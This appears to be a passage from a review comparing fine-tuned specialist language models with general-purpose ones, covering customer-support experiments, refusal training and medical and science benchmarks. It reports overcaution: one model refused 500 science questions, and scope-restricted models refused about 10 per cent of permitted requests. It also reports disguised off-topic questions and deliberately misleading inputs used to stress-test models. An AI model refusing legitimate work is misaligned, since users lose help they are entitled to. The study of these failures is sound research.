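None of these tests compares specialists with frontier generalists under equal conditions. Alkaeed and colleagues tested only small open models and left frontier models and step-by-step reasoning for later work. Sadanandan and Behzadan included two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which flipped on 19.3 and 22.8 per cent of the Boston rewordings. But these models received only the 500 hardest questions, chosen because many models had flipped on them, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the table. A medical benchmark that asks each question once can't show whether a frontier model's answers change with the wording.

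## Requests outside the task a specialist was trained for

Rewording a request leaves the task unchanged, but a specialist may also receive requests for other tasks, for example when a router misdirects them. Customer-support experiments by Laskar and colleagues show that specialists can do far worse on such requests than their base models, especially when the new task requires a different kind of output.

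### Eight customer-support tasks

Laskar and colleagues argue that customer-support products like those of Dialpad, their employer, favour small models because they cost less to run, and that small models need fine-tuning to do the work well. A company then has to choose between one model per task and a single model for all of them. To compare the options, they trained more than 200 models from 13 open, instruction-tuned base models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The eight tasks form two groups:

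| Group | Task | Required output | Training / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Intent classification | One of 27 labels | 26,872 / 818 |
| Public | Question answering | An answer based on help articles | 200 / 200 |
| Public | Dialogue summarisation | A short summary | 14,731 / 1,637 |
| Public | Chatbot response | A reply, a follow-up question or a call to a software tool | 15,000 / 3,952 |
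| Internal | Action items | A list of things to do after the call | 5,755 / 646 |
| Internal | Call outcome | One of 30 labels | 2,611 / 315 |
| Internal | Meeting summaries | A summary of a given length and layout | 7,829 / 925 |
| Internal | Call purpose | A label from a shortlist in the prompt | 1,596 / 200 |

Each specialist was tested on its own task and the other three in its group. Labels were scored by exact match and written answers by word overlap. Outsiders can repeat only the half of the tests that uses public data, because Dialpad can't release its customers' calls.

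The table below compares some of the specialists with their base models, used zero-shot. The base model is Qwen3 8B for the chatbot specialist and Qwen3.5 9B for the others.

| Specialist | Tested on | Specialist's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot response | Chatbot response | 42.3 | 29.4 |
| Chatbot response | Question answering | 18.1 | 49.0 |
| Chatbot response | Dialogue summarisation | 14.4 | 38.2 |
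| Action items | Meeting summaries | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| Meeting summaries | Action items | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Call outcome | Call outcome | 84.4 | 49.8 |
| Call outcome | Action items | 3.6 | 49.2 |
| Call outcome | Meeting summaries | 3.5 | 52.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the chatbot specialist's score on its own task by 13 points but lowered its scores on the other two tasks by 31 and 24 points. The call-outcome specialist lost nearly all its points on writing tasks. But the action-items specialist scored about 5 points higher than its base model on meeting summaries, although it wasn't trained on them.

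Laskar and colleagues conclude that skills transfer better between tasks with similar outputs. The internal tasks support this fairly well, because all four start from the same kind of call transcript, so a difference in input can't explain why one specialist transfers and another fails. The outputs have to be quite similar, though, because the call-outcome specialist also fell to near zero on call purpose, which is another labelling task. It had trained on a fixed list of 30 labels, and the call-purpose prompts offer 8 to 10 labels from a different list, so it probably kept choosing from its own list.

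### Why the output format matters so much

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, tracked this kind of failure during fine-tuning. They trained mT5, a Google language model with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". Along the way, they tested it on general-knowledge questions, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 steps, 90 per cent of its answers to those questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" to more than 99 per cent of requests to translate English into German.

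The model learned to answer with one of two words before it learned to judge sentences. To show this, Wang and colleagues made a copy of the training data with the labels shuffled, which left nothing to learn except this format. They then compared the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) on the real and the shuffled data. At the start the gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

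This order makes sense because making "True" and "False" more likely on every input reduces the loss on all the training examples at once, while judging the sentences correctly requires changes that differ from one example to the next. Nothing in the data penalises the model for also making those words more likely when someone asks for a translation. Dialpad's models show the same gap between format and content. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B both gave a valid call-outcome label about 96 or 97 per cent of the time, but one chose the right label 76 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent.

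Wang and colleagues also found a way to keep the model from learning most of the task's format. They first froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a short run of adjustable numbers placed before the input. Then they froze the soft prompt, fine-tuned the model with it attached, and removed it for other tasks. One test asked for a summary of a report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. The ordinary fine-tuned model answered "True". The model trained in two stages wrote that Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix, whereas the original mT5 had named the British Grand Prix. Much of the off-task failure therefore seems to come from format, although the experiment doesn't prove that the ordinary fine-tuned model could still summarise.

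If so, a specialist whose output format doesn't change should lose little elsewhere. Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, provides a test. He made three copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, and trained each to continue text from one domain for 2,000 steps, with the first four layers frozen. These are the losses on held-out text, where lower is better:

| Model | Code | Science | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
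| Base model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 |

In Kumaresan's tests, loss rose in five of the six off-domain cases, by 0.003 to 0.087, and the fiction specialist got very slightly better at science. Within their own domains, the specialists improved by 0.21 to 0.75. Kumaresan describes a steady off-domain decline and calls it catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for training that overwrites earlier abilities, but the decline is much milder than that term suggests. The science specialist got worse outside its domain than the others did. It had trained on exam questions with supporting passages, probably the most formulaic of the three collections. This pattern fits the format explanation, though a single small model isn't enough to confirm it.

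The amount of pretraining may matter too. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo from different stages of pretraining. Matching the fine-tuning format was crucial for early checkpoints, while later ones kept their ability to follow instructions. The paper interprets fine-tuning as mainly teaching a model how to lay out its answers. But even a fully pretrained, instruction-tuned model can stop following instructions, as Dialpad's call-outcome specialist did.

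### The tuning method and the size of the loss

In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and layer-selective tuning as ways of making a specialist from Qwen3 8B. Layer-selective tuning changes only the bottom four and top 16 layers. They trained the model on chemistry, on physics, or on translation between English and eight languages with little available text, using questions and final answers with no reasoning in between. Each cell gives the specialist's score on its own task, then its average on five unrelated benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and coding.

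| Model | Chemistry | Physics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.3 / 42.2 | 90.2 / 42.2 | 29.5 / 42.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.7 / 33.6 | 90.7 / 16.3 | 35.9 / 6.9 |
| LoRA | 28.6 / 42.7 | 92.8 / 38.0 | 20.5 / 41.4 |
| Layer-selective tuning | 29.6 / 44.0 | 93.7 / 38.5 | 35.7 / 39.1 |

Chemistry was the only field where full fine-tuning gained much in return for its off-task losses. In physics, it gained half a point on the target task and lost 26 points elsewhere. In translation, layer-selective tuning scored within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning and kept nearly all of the base model's general ability.

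The format of the training data probably explains part of this as well. Qwen3 8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the training data contained answers without reasoning. On chemistry questions, the base model produced one properly delimited block of reasoning in 88 per cent of its responses, compared with 93 per cent for the layer-selective specialist, 41 per cent for the LoRA model and 9 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model. The few blocks that the fully fine-tuned model completed averaged 233 words, against about 2,500 for the base model. A model that no longer reasons at length will struggle with mathematics and code.

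Tu and colleagues also tried to control the loss directly, with a penalty for drifting from the base model's predictions. Raising the penalty strength from 0.05 to 0.5 improved the chemistry specialist's off-task average from 30.0 to 36.1 but lowered its chemistry score from 39.4 to 22.4. At the strongest setting, it was barely better than the base model at chemistry and still worse at everything else. Layer-selective tuning did better both on chemistry and off-task, so the size of the drift can't be all that matters.

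LoRA protected general ability here, but it isn't a dependable way to make a specialist. It left the translation model 9 points worse at translation than its base. Kumaresan's LoRA specialists also did worse than the base model in their own domains, by an average of 1.5 per cent at rank 8 and 20 per cent at rank 64. He attributes this to overfitting.

### One model for every task, or tasks added one by one

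Dialpad's simplest alternative to a set of specialists was a single model trained on all four tasks in a group at once. With full fine-tuning, the specialists outscored this multi-task model on the public tasks by 1.2 points on average and 2.8 at most. On the internal tasks, the gap was at most 2.5 points in either direction for 12 of the 13 base models, and the multi-task model scored higher for four of them. The exception was Qwen3 1.7B, whose specialists averaged 64.5 and whose multi-task version averaged 58.0. Laskar and colleagues found no model size above or below which specialists become worthwhile.

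On the internal tasks, Qwen3 8B averaged 44.7 zero-shot, 67.5 with multi-task training and 69.1 as four specialists, so nearly all the gain from fine-tuning was available without narrow specialisation. But the multi-task model was still trained on only four tasks. A fifth, which the tests didn't include, would be as unfamiliar to it as summarisation is to the call-outcome model.

LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results for most single-task models. Of the seven base models trained with both methods, all seven had a higher public average with LoRA, and six had a higher internal average with full fine-tuning. The gap was largest for the smallest models. On call outcome, Qwen3 0.6B scored 73.3 with full fine-tuning and 42.9 with LoRA.

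Companies also add tasks over time, and training a model on one task after another makes forgetting easy to see. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the four public tasks in the order shown here, then tested the final model on all of them:

| Qwen3 8B | Intent classification | Question answering | Dialogue summarisation | Chatbot response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, zero-shot | 89.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 |
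| Separate specialists, full fine-tuning | 99.5 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| In sequence, full fine-tuning | 25.9 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| In sequence, LoRA | 78.6 | 30.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 |

LoRA preserved the first task much better than full fine-tuning did, but its score of 78.6 is still 11 points below the base model's. Question answering is an unusual case, because even its own specialist scored below the base model. LoRA did better when Qwen3.5 9B was fine-tuned on the internal tasks in sequence, and the final model scored above the base model on all four. With full fine-tuning, the final model scored 46.1 on action items, compared with 61.3 for the specialist and 49.2 for the base model.

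The order of training tasks determines which skill suffers. When Laskar and colleagues reversed the public sequence under full fine-tuning, intent classification, now trained last, scored 98.9, while chatbot response, now trained first, fell to 27.4, about the base model's score. They advise companies to retrain on all the tasks together if they can, and otherwise to train the most important task last. Averaging a specialist's weights with its base model's also recovered some off-task ability.

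### How good a router has to be

Laskar and colleagues advise against deploying specialists without reliable routing. They didn't test a router, but their scores allow a rough estimate of what "reliable" means. Suppose the right specialist scores s on a request, the wrong one scores o, and a multi-task model that needs no router scores m. If a share e of requests goes to the wrong specialist, the specialists come out ahead only when

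(1 − e)s + e·o > m, which means e < (s − m) / (s − o)

On dialogue summaries, the Qwen3 8B specialist scores 53.0 and the multi-task model scores 52.6. If misdirected requests go to the chatbot specialist, they score 14.4, so the specialists lose their lead over the multi-task model once the router misdirects more than about 1 per cent of requests. They stay ahead of the base model, which scores 38.2, until 38 per cent are misdirected. On call outcome, the Qwen3 1.7B specialist scores 76.2 and the multi-task version scores 54.6, so the router could misdirect 28 per cent of requests before the specialists lost their lead, even if every misdirected request scored zero.

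The calculation treats all points as equal, which makes specialists look better than they are. A customer who gets the label "voicemail success" instead of a meeting summary gets nothing useful. Confusing two tasks with similar outputs does much less harm, so a router's overall accuracy matters less than which tasks it confuses.

Kumaresan's routers made both kinds of error. His system runs every specialist on every input and trains a small router to weight their predictions, so each added specialist increases the computation needed. With 20 specialists, the router gave the chemistry specialist about 38 per cent of the weight on medical text and the medical specialist 53 per cent of the weight on chemistry text. Both domains still improved on the base model by more than 13 per cent. In a separate experiment on four domains, one run in three gave the Tamil specialist 99.8 per cent of the weight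 on Yoruba text, so a router's confidence evidently isn't enough to catch its mistakes. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 41.5, close to the base model's 41.9, whereas the Yoruba specialist would have lowered it to 7.7.

A router also needs somewhere to send requests that belong to no specialist. A general model is the obvious choice, since specialists can score close to zero on tasks they weren't trained for, but Dialpad's experiments don't cover such requests.

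### Declining or answering wrongly

A specialist that refused off-task requests would be much safer than one that answered them badly, but no published study appears to measure which happens when a specialist is trained only on its own task. The Dialpad scores don't distinguish the two, because a polite refusal shares few words with a reference summary and would score about as badly as a stray label. The clearest indication is the mT5 experiment, in which the model gave wrong answers in its usual format. But unlike most current chat models, mT5 had never learned to refuse anything.

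Research on refusal has instead studied how to train models to refuse requests outside their task. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) gave models a set of permitted tasks, such as judging sentiment, and trained them to reply "I cannot answer that" to others. They then tested the models on kinds of request absent from this training, including recipes and school mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the examples of forbidden requests were varied, but a method called circuit breakers did better when they had little variety. This method trains the network to move its internal representation of a forbidden request to a right angle with the original, which disrupts the output, while leaving the representations of permitted requests unchanged.

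Simply telling a model to stay on its task worked poorly. In one set of tests, where the permitted tasks were classification and writing, the refusal rate for unfamiliar kinds of request was 42 per cent with this instruction and 79 per cent with circuit breakers. With either method, models also refused about 10 per cent of permitted requests. *OffTopicEval* (2025) used written policies to turn 20 open models into 21 kinds of single-purpose assistant, and the models often answered disguised off-topic questions. These were general models with instructions, so the results are a reason for caution about that approach but do not measure how specialists behave.

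A small number of refusal examples may not be enough either. *Steering to Say No* (2026) fine-tuned models that handle both images and text to refuse out-of-scope questions, using 200 examples. Refusal rates on mathematics ranged from 8 to 88.5 per cent across the test settings, while those on art theory stayed above 90 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs did better than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons, and the paper attributes fine-tuning's unreliability to the small training set. A company that wants its ticket model to refuse other work would therefore need to train it to refuse many different kinds of request, and to check that it still accepts tickets.

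## Specialists against general-purpose models on independent benchmarks

The developers of a specialist model can choose tests that suit it, so benchmarks that other people wrote are a better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar questions. On five such benchmarks in medicine and science, large general-purpose models ranked first every time, though many of the specialists were probably much smaller. In studies that also tested a specialist's base model, fine-tuning usually helped a little or made no clear difference.

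### Patients' questions from online forums

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collected 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. Each case describes a patient, asks a question and has an answer from a verified physician, and all of them date from 2023 or later. A small language model converted each physician's answer into about six criteria, such as naming the likely cause, and gave each one a weight between −10 and 10. Negative weights penalise mistakes, such as suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then judged which criteria each answer met. The score for a case is

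score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose a case has positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a penalty of −8. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but also incurs the penalty scores (10 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 30 per cent. A largely correct answer can therefore get a low score.

The benchmark tested 38 models zero-shot, eight of them medical. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2 per cent. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6, and Google's MedGemma 27B scored 5.9. Yan and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform medical ones, but Baichuan-M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro (18.3) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0). Baichuan-M3 is also much larger than the other medical models whose names give a size, with 235 billion weights compared with their 4 to 32 billion.

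Yan and colleagues note that MedGemma roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4), and take this as a sign that medical tuning makes good use of a small model's weights. But Qwen3 14B, a general-purpose model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4. The benchmark didn't include MedGemma's base model, Gemma, so MedGemma's low score doesn't show whether medical training helped or hurt it.

The grading, done by GPT-4.1, is imperfect too. On a sample of 50 cases, its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with those of two physicians. That is probably good enough to trust a gap of 14 points between two models, but not the gap of 0.6 between Baichuan-M3 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 might also favor OpenAI's models, but any such effect can't be large, because GPT-4o scored only 5.1 per cent and GPT-4.1 itself scored 13.8, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

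Baichuan-M3 came closest to GPT-5.2 on factual accuracy, with an error rate of 44 per cent against 38. The gap was wider on completeness (64 against 50) and quality of communication (67 against 50). Compared with GPT-OSS 120B, Baichuan-M3 made slightly fewer factual errors but more errors of every other kind, which would make sense if medical training mainly adds facts. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of several leading models. Between 35 and 48 per cent of the failures came from ignoring details of the patient's case, while invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for 8 per cent or less, so additional medical knowledge would have prevented few of them.

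### New cases, with and without a literature search

Most of the 38 models (32) did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to models having seen older cases during training and partly to outdated knowledge. They tested six models more closely on cases from January 2026, first unaided and then with relevant medical texts retrieved by a search system. Scores are percentages:

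| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.4 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

Baichuan-M3, the medical model, had the smallest drop, 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 to 6.8 for the general models. This may not reflect greater robustness, because Baichuan-M3 came out in January 2026 and the others came out or stopped training earlier, so the new cases were probably less new to it. It was still 12 points behind GPT-5.2.

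The search system helped the weaker general models most. Qwen3 14B gained 6.8 points, while GPT-5.2 gained only 0.3. Grok 4.1 had fallen just behind Baichuan-M3 on the new cases, but with search it moved about 2 points ahead. Search can thus make up for some of a general model's missing medical knowledge without fine-tuning.

### MedGemma and its base model on three benchmarks

Three other benchmarks tested MedGemma 27B alongside Gemma 27B, the general model from which Google made it, so they offer a matched pair.

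*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. The benchmark used 81 meta-analyses from 24 medical specialties. In one condition, the model saw only the title and worked from memory, breaking the question into smaller ones and revising its draft. In the others, it received either the abstracts of all the pooled studies or the results of a search through 25,000 abstracts, which returned 5 or 10 for each smaller question. Three language models compared the result with the published conclusion and scored it from 0 to 5.

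Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025), in *HIVMedQA*, tested ten models on open-ended questions about HIV care. The questions ranged in difficulty from basic ones, such as how HIV spreads, to detailed case histories from the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers that an expert had validated.

*CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 534 multiple-choice questions from exams in which French medical students appraise a research paper. The models received the paper's text. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one.

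| Test | Scale | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMeta, title only | 0–5 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| MedMeta, 5 abstracts per search | 0–5 | 2.37 | 2.68 |
| MedMeta, 10 abstracts per search | 0–5 | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| MedMeta, all the right abstracts | 0–5 | 2.58 | 2.72 |
| HIVMedQA, comprehension | 1–5 | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| HIVMedQA, reasoning | 1–5 | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| HIVMedQA, knowledge recall | 1–5 | 3.94 | 4.38 |
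| CareMedEval, full paper | share exactly right | 0.27 | 0.28 |

MedGemma was ahead in every row, and its lead was largest when it answered from memory. Ha and colleagues conclude that supplying sources largely cancels the benefit of medical training, and the CareMedEval results suggest the same. The evidence in MedMeta is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With all the right abstracts, MedGemma led by 0.14, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). With five abstracts per search, which is closer to how a real system would work, it led by 0.31, but the study reports no significance test for that lead.

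Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science also rated the conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses. Their ratings gave MedGemma a lead of 0.43 when the models answered from memory and 0.15 when they had all the abstracts, almost the same as the leads from the language models' ratings. Neither lead was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 20 items. The results are consistent with a real but modest benefit that shrinks when good sources are available.

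HIVMedQA's harder questions come from a licensing exam that medical models often train on, which may have favored MedGemma. The study's margins of error come from asking each model the same questions five times, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with different questions.

Two of the studies also changed the inputs to mislead the models. Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts. MedGemma's score fell to 1.00 and Gemma's to 0.98, lower than either had scored with no abstracts. MedGemma's better recall of medical facts evidently didn't help it reject false evidence, and none of the five other models did much better. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues added misleading remarks to their hardest questions, for example that the doctor had recently diagnosed lung cancer in a similar patient. NVLM, a general model with 72 billion weights, lost 0.32 points,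 while Meditron 3, a medical model of about the same size, lost only 0.04. These two models aren't a matched pair, so medical training may not be the reason for the difference.

### Medical models that did worse than general ones

MedGemma may be better than most medical models. On HIVMedQA, the medical models Meditron 3 and Med42 scored 3.40 and 3.45 for reasoning, while the general-purpose Llama 3.3 scored 3.68. All three have 70 billion weights, so size doesn't explain the difference. But the medical models probably started from earlier versions of Llama, so Llama 3.3's higher score may partly reflect improvements in the base model. Med42 also left several questions unanswered, which lowered its score.

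Bonzi and colleagues tested two more pairs of a specialist and its base model. II-Medical-8B got 13 per cent of the questions exactly right, and its base model, Qwen3-8B, got 19 per cent. This was the only statistically significant difference among their three pairs. On a partial-credit score modelled on the real exam, II-Medical-8B got 0.30 and Qwen3-8B got 0.42. In the other pair, whose models have 3 billion weights, the medically trained model got 11 per cent of the questions exactly right and its base model got 10 per cent.

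Neither model in the 8-billion-weight pair was at its best, because the prompt asked only for the letters of the correct options. When Qwen3-8B could write out its reasoning first, its score rose from 19 to 35 per cent, a much larger change than the difference between the two models. The exam questions were in French, and fine-tuning on medical text in another language could have weakened II-Medical-8B's French, although the study doesn't test this. As in the clinical rewording study, medical training doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

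### How much of the gap medical training closed

The three benchmarks that tested MedGemma also show how far Gemma trailed the best general model, and how much of that gap medical training closed:

| Test | Best general model | Its lead over Gemma | MedGemma's lead over Gemma | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMeta, title only | Gemini Flash 2.5 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 35% |
| MedMeta, all the right abstracts | Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 24% |
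| HIVMedQA, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.36 | 69% |
| CareMedEval, full paper | GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 5% |

On these results, the larger general-purpose model is the better choice each time. Medical training narrowed the gap, but MedGemma still scored lower because its base model, Gemma, started well behind.

Other choices mattered more than medical training on MedMeta. Giving Gemma all the right abstracts raised its score by 0.81, twice the gain from medical training when the models worked from memory. The choice of base model also mattered. Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of MedGemma's size, scored 2.27 from memory against MedGemma's 2.17, and the two tied at 2.72 with all the abstracts.

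Gemini's lead on MedMeta may be slightly inflated. Gemini Flash 2.5 also helped select the test items, because Ha and colleagues kept only the meta-analyses whose conclusions it rated as possible to infer from the abstracts. A larger Gemini model was one of the three judges. Both roles affect the comparison with Gemini more than the comparison between MedGemma and Gemma.

### Science models on laboratory evidence

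The medical benchmarks are already somewhat out of date, since the newest OpenAI model in any of them is GPT-5.2. A science benchmark compares specialists with much stronger general models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts wrote the questions from published papers and their own laboratory data. A typical question gives text and evidence such as a spectrum, a gel image or a microscope picture, and the answer has to follow from that evidence. A language model marked each final answer right or wrong. A second language model marked the same set of 1,111 answers and disagreed with the first on one.

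Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four science models 25.0. All four science models belong to one family, Intern, and their scores ranged from 16.3 to 32.8. The best of them, Intern-S2, still beat eight of the 24 general models.

One of those eight was Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 500 questions, and refusals counted as wrong answers. It got 342 of the other 616 right, or 56 per cent, about the same rate as the winner, though the questions it answered may have been easier than average. Claude models refused questions on topics such as viruses and the structure of pathogens, so a biologist who works on viruses might get more use from a less accurate science model that answers them.

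Han and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training or settings, and they don't pair any science model with its own base model. But size can't be the whole explanation. Intern-S1 Pro, which its makers describe as a trillion-scale model, finished last of the 28 models with 16.3 per cent, while a preview version of Intern-S2 with 35 billion weights scored 22.0 per cent.

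Part of the gap probably comes from how well the models read images. Han and colleagues also ran the questions with the images removed:

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 |
| Intern-S2 | 32.8 | 20.7 |
| Intern-S2 Preview, 35 billion weights | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3 | 15.6 |

Intern-S1 Pro scored almost as well without the images as with them, while Gemini 4 Argon gained more than 23 points from the images and Intern-S2 gained 12. GPT-6 Astra's low score without images partly reflects caution, because it declined to answer 48 per cent of the questions on the grounds that the image was missing. Intern-S2 declined for that reason on only 4 per cent and Argon on under 1 per cent, so general ability alone doesn't ensure that a model will decline when evidence is missing.

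Han and colleagues also used language models to classify the tested models' mistakes, and experts reviewed the results. For three of the four science models, about 40 per cent of the errors came from relying on familiar science instead of looking at what the image showed, compared with a median of 21.5 per cent across all 28 models. Strong expectations about a field may make a model more likely to overlook evidence that contradicts them, which would be a serious weakness in research. But the fourth science model was close to the median at 24.3 per cent, and with no base models to compare, the cause could be weak vision just as easily as scientific training.

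Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general models tested. The best Qwen model scored 41.8 per cent, 13 points behind the winner, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. Alibaba still has a commercial interest in how general models compare with specialised ones.

### Clinical products

Many doctors use language models through products, which may add a search system for medical literature. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks. Han and colleagues cite this result alongside their own and suggest that neither further training nor a search system necessarily improves a model.

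Product results are weak evidence about fine-tuning by itself. A clinical tool might contain a fine-tuned medical model, or it might be a search system built around an ordinary general model and specialised only through its sources and instructions. Poor performance by the second kind wouldn't be evidence against fine-tuning. A product could also lose because its underlying model is old or small. In Yan and colleagues' test on new cases, adding a search system nearly doubled Qwen3 14B's score to 15.5 per cent, but GPT-5.2 scored 36.8 per cent without one.

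Such a product could also score lower than a general-purpose model on benchmarks and still be more useful in a clinic. Exam questions test knowledge that frontier models already have, whereas a doctor may want a recent guideline and a source to check. LiveMedBench is closer to practice because it uses questions from real cases, but none of its five scoring categories covers whether an answer cites its sources.

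A better test would compare each product with its own underlying model without the search system, and with a frontier model that has a search system. The first comparison would show what the product adds, and the second would show whether a hospital could do as well with a general model. Clinicians would need to judge answers to real questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. The funding should come from someone who sells neither the products nor the models, because whoever runs the test chooses the questions and the measure of success.

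## How the choice of test set changes the specialist's measured advantage

On LiveMedBench and the other outside benchmarks in medicine and science, a general-purpose model always came first. Specialists often win instead when the test comes from the same source as their training data. In a customer-support study, Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on four tasks at once and compared it with closed commercial models prompted zero-shot with plain task instructions. The fine-tuned model beat them on both the public tasks and Dialpad's internal ones. Whether it would also beat them on other tests depends on where its advantage came from.

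### Labels, cue words and prompts

Part of the fine-tuned model's advantage comes from learning how a company labels its data. Dialpad's 30 call outcomes include "unsuccessful contact" and "voicemail success", and a call that ends with a voicemail message could arguably be either. The fine-tuned model had 2,611 labelled calls to learn Dialpad's labelling habits from, while a general model had to work from the category names. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5 9B from 49.8 to 85.7 per cent on this task, and some of that gain probably came from learning those habits rather than from understanding phone calls better.

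Training labels matter just as much in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which covers relation extraction, or identifying how two things in a sentence are related. On a benchmark from 2010, fine-tuned models with under a billion weights scored 0.88 and frontier models scored 0.70. But a fine-tuned system from 2019 had already reached 0.89, so having the benchmark's training labels seems to matter more on this benchmark than being a stronger language model. The experiments didn't test the fine-tuned models outside their training domain.

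A specialist can also learn a shortcut that works only on its home data. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, trained models to tell which of four Reddit mental-health forums a post came from. Of the posts from the anxiety forum, 69 per cent contain "anxiety" or a variant of it. Huynh and Pham therefore tested most of their models twice, the second time with the names of all the conditions deleted. These are the F1 scores for anxiety posts:

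| Model | Original posts | Condition names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier, trained on the posts | 0.781 | 0.632 |
| MentalBERT, 110 million weights, fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, zero-shot | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 0.846 | not tested |

The fine-tuned Qwen model led GPT-5.6 Luna by less than a point on the original posts but trailed it by 16 points on the edited ones, where Qwen found only 42 per cent of the anxiety posts. Huynh and Pham point out that an early-warning system is most useful for people who haven't yet named their condition. Their test doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the dependence on keywords, because they didn't test the Qwen model before fine-tuning. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, which a fine-tuned model may handle badly even if it doesn't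 depend on keywords. MentalBERT, which is also fine-tuned, lost only 13 points and nearly matched GPT-5.6 Luna on the edited posts.

The table also shows how much the result depends on the comparison model. The fine-tuned Qwen model narrowly beats GPT-5.6 Luna on the original posts but trails Claude Sonnet 5 by 3.4 points. GPT-5.6 Luna gave no valid label for 15 per cent of the posts, and each of these counted as an error. A clearer prompt or a second attempt might have produced valid labels for some of them.

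Prompts can account for most of a fine-tuned model's measured advantage. The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to filter financial documents, for instance by judging whether a news article matters to its investors. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, reports that frontier models averaged about 50 per cent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts, who also redefined some of the tasks, raised this to the mid-70s. The fund's fine-tuned model scored 84.7 per cent, so its advantage over the frontier average was about 35 points with the plain prompt and about 10 with the expert one. Its advantage over the best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT 5.5, was 6.5 points.

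### Contamination and easy tests

Contamination, meaning that a model has already seen test items during training, can raise the score of either a specialist or a general-purpose model. Public test questions may be in any model's pretraining data. A specialist's developers also collect more data from the same field and may pick up the test questions with it. Huynh and Pham removed 58 posts that appeared in more than one of their training, validation and test sets. Such checks catch exact copies but miss close paraphrases. In the customer-support study, every fully fine-tuned specialist with at least 1.7 billion weights in the main comparison scored 99 per cent or more on sorting messages into 27 intents. The task may be easy, or the test messages may closely resemble the training messages.

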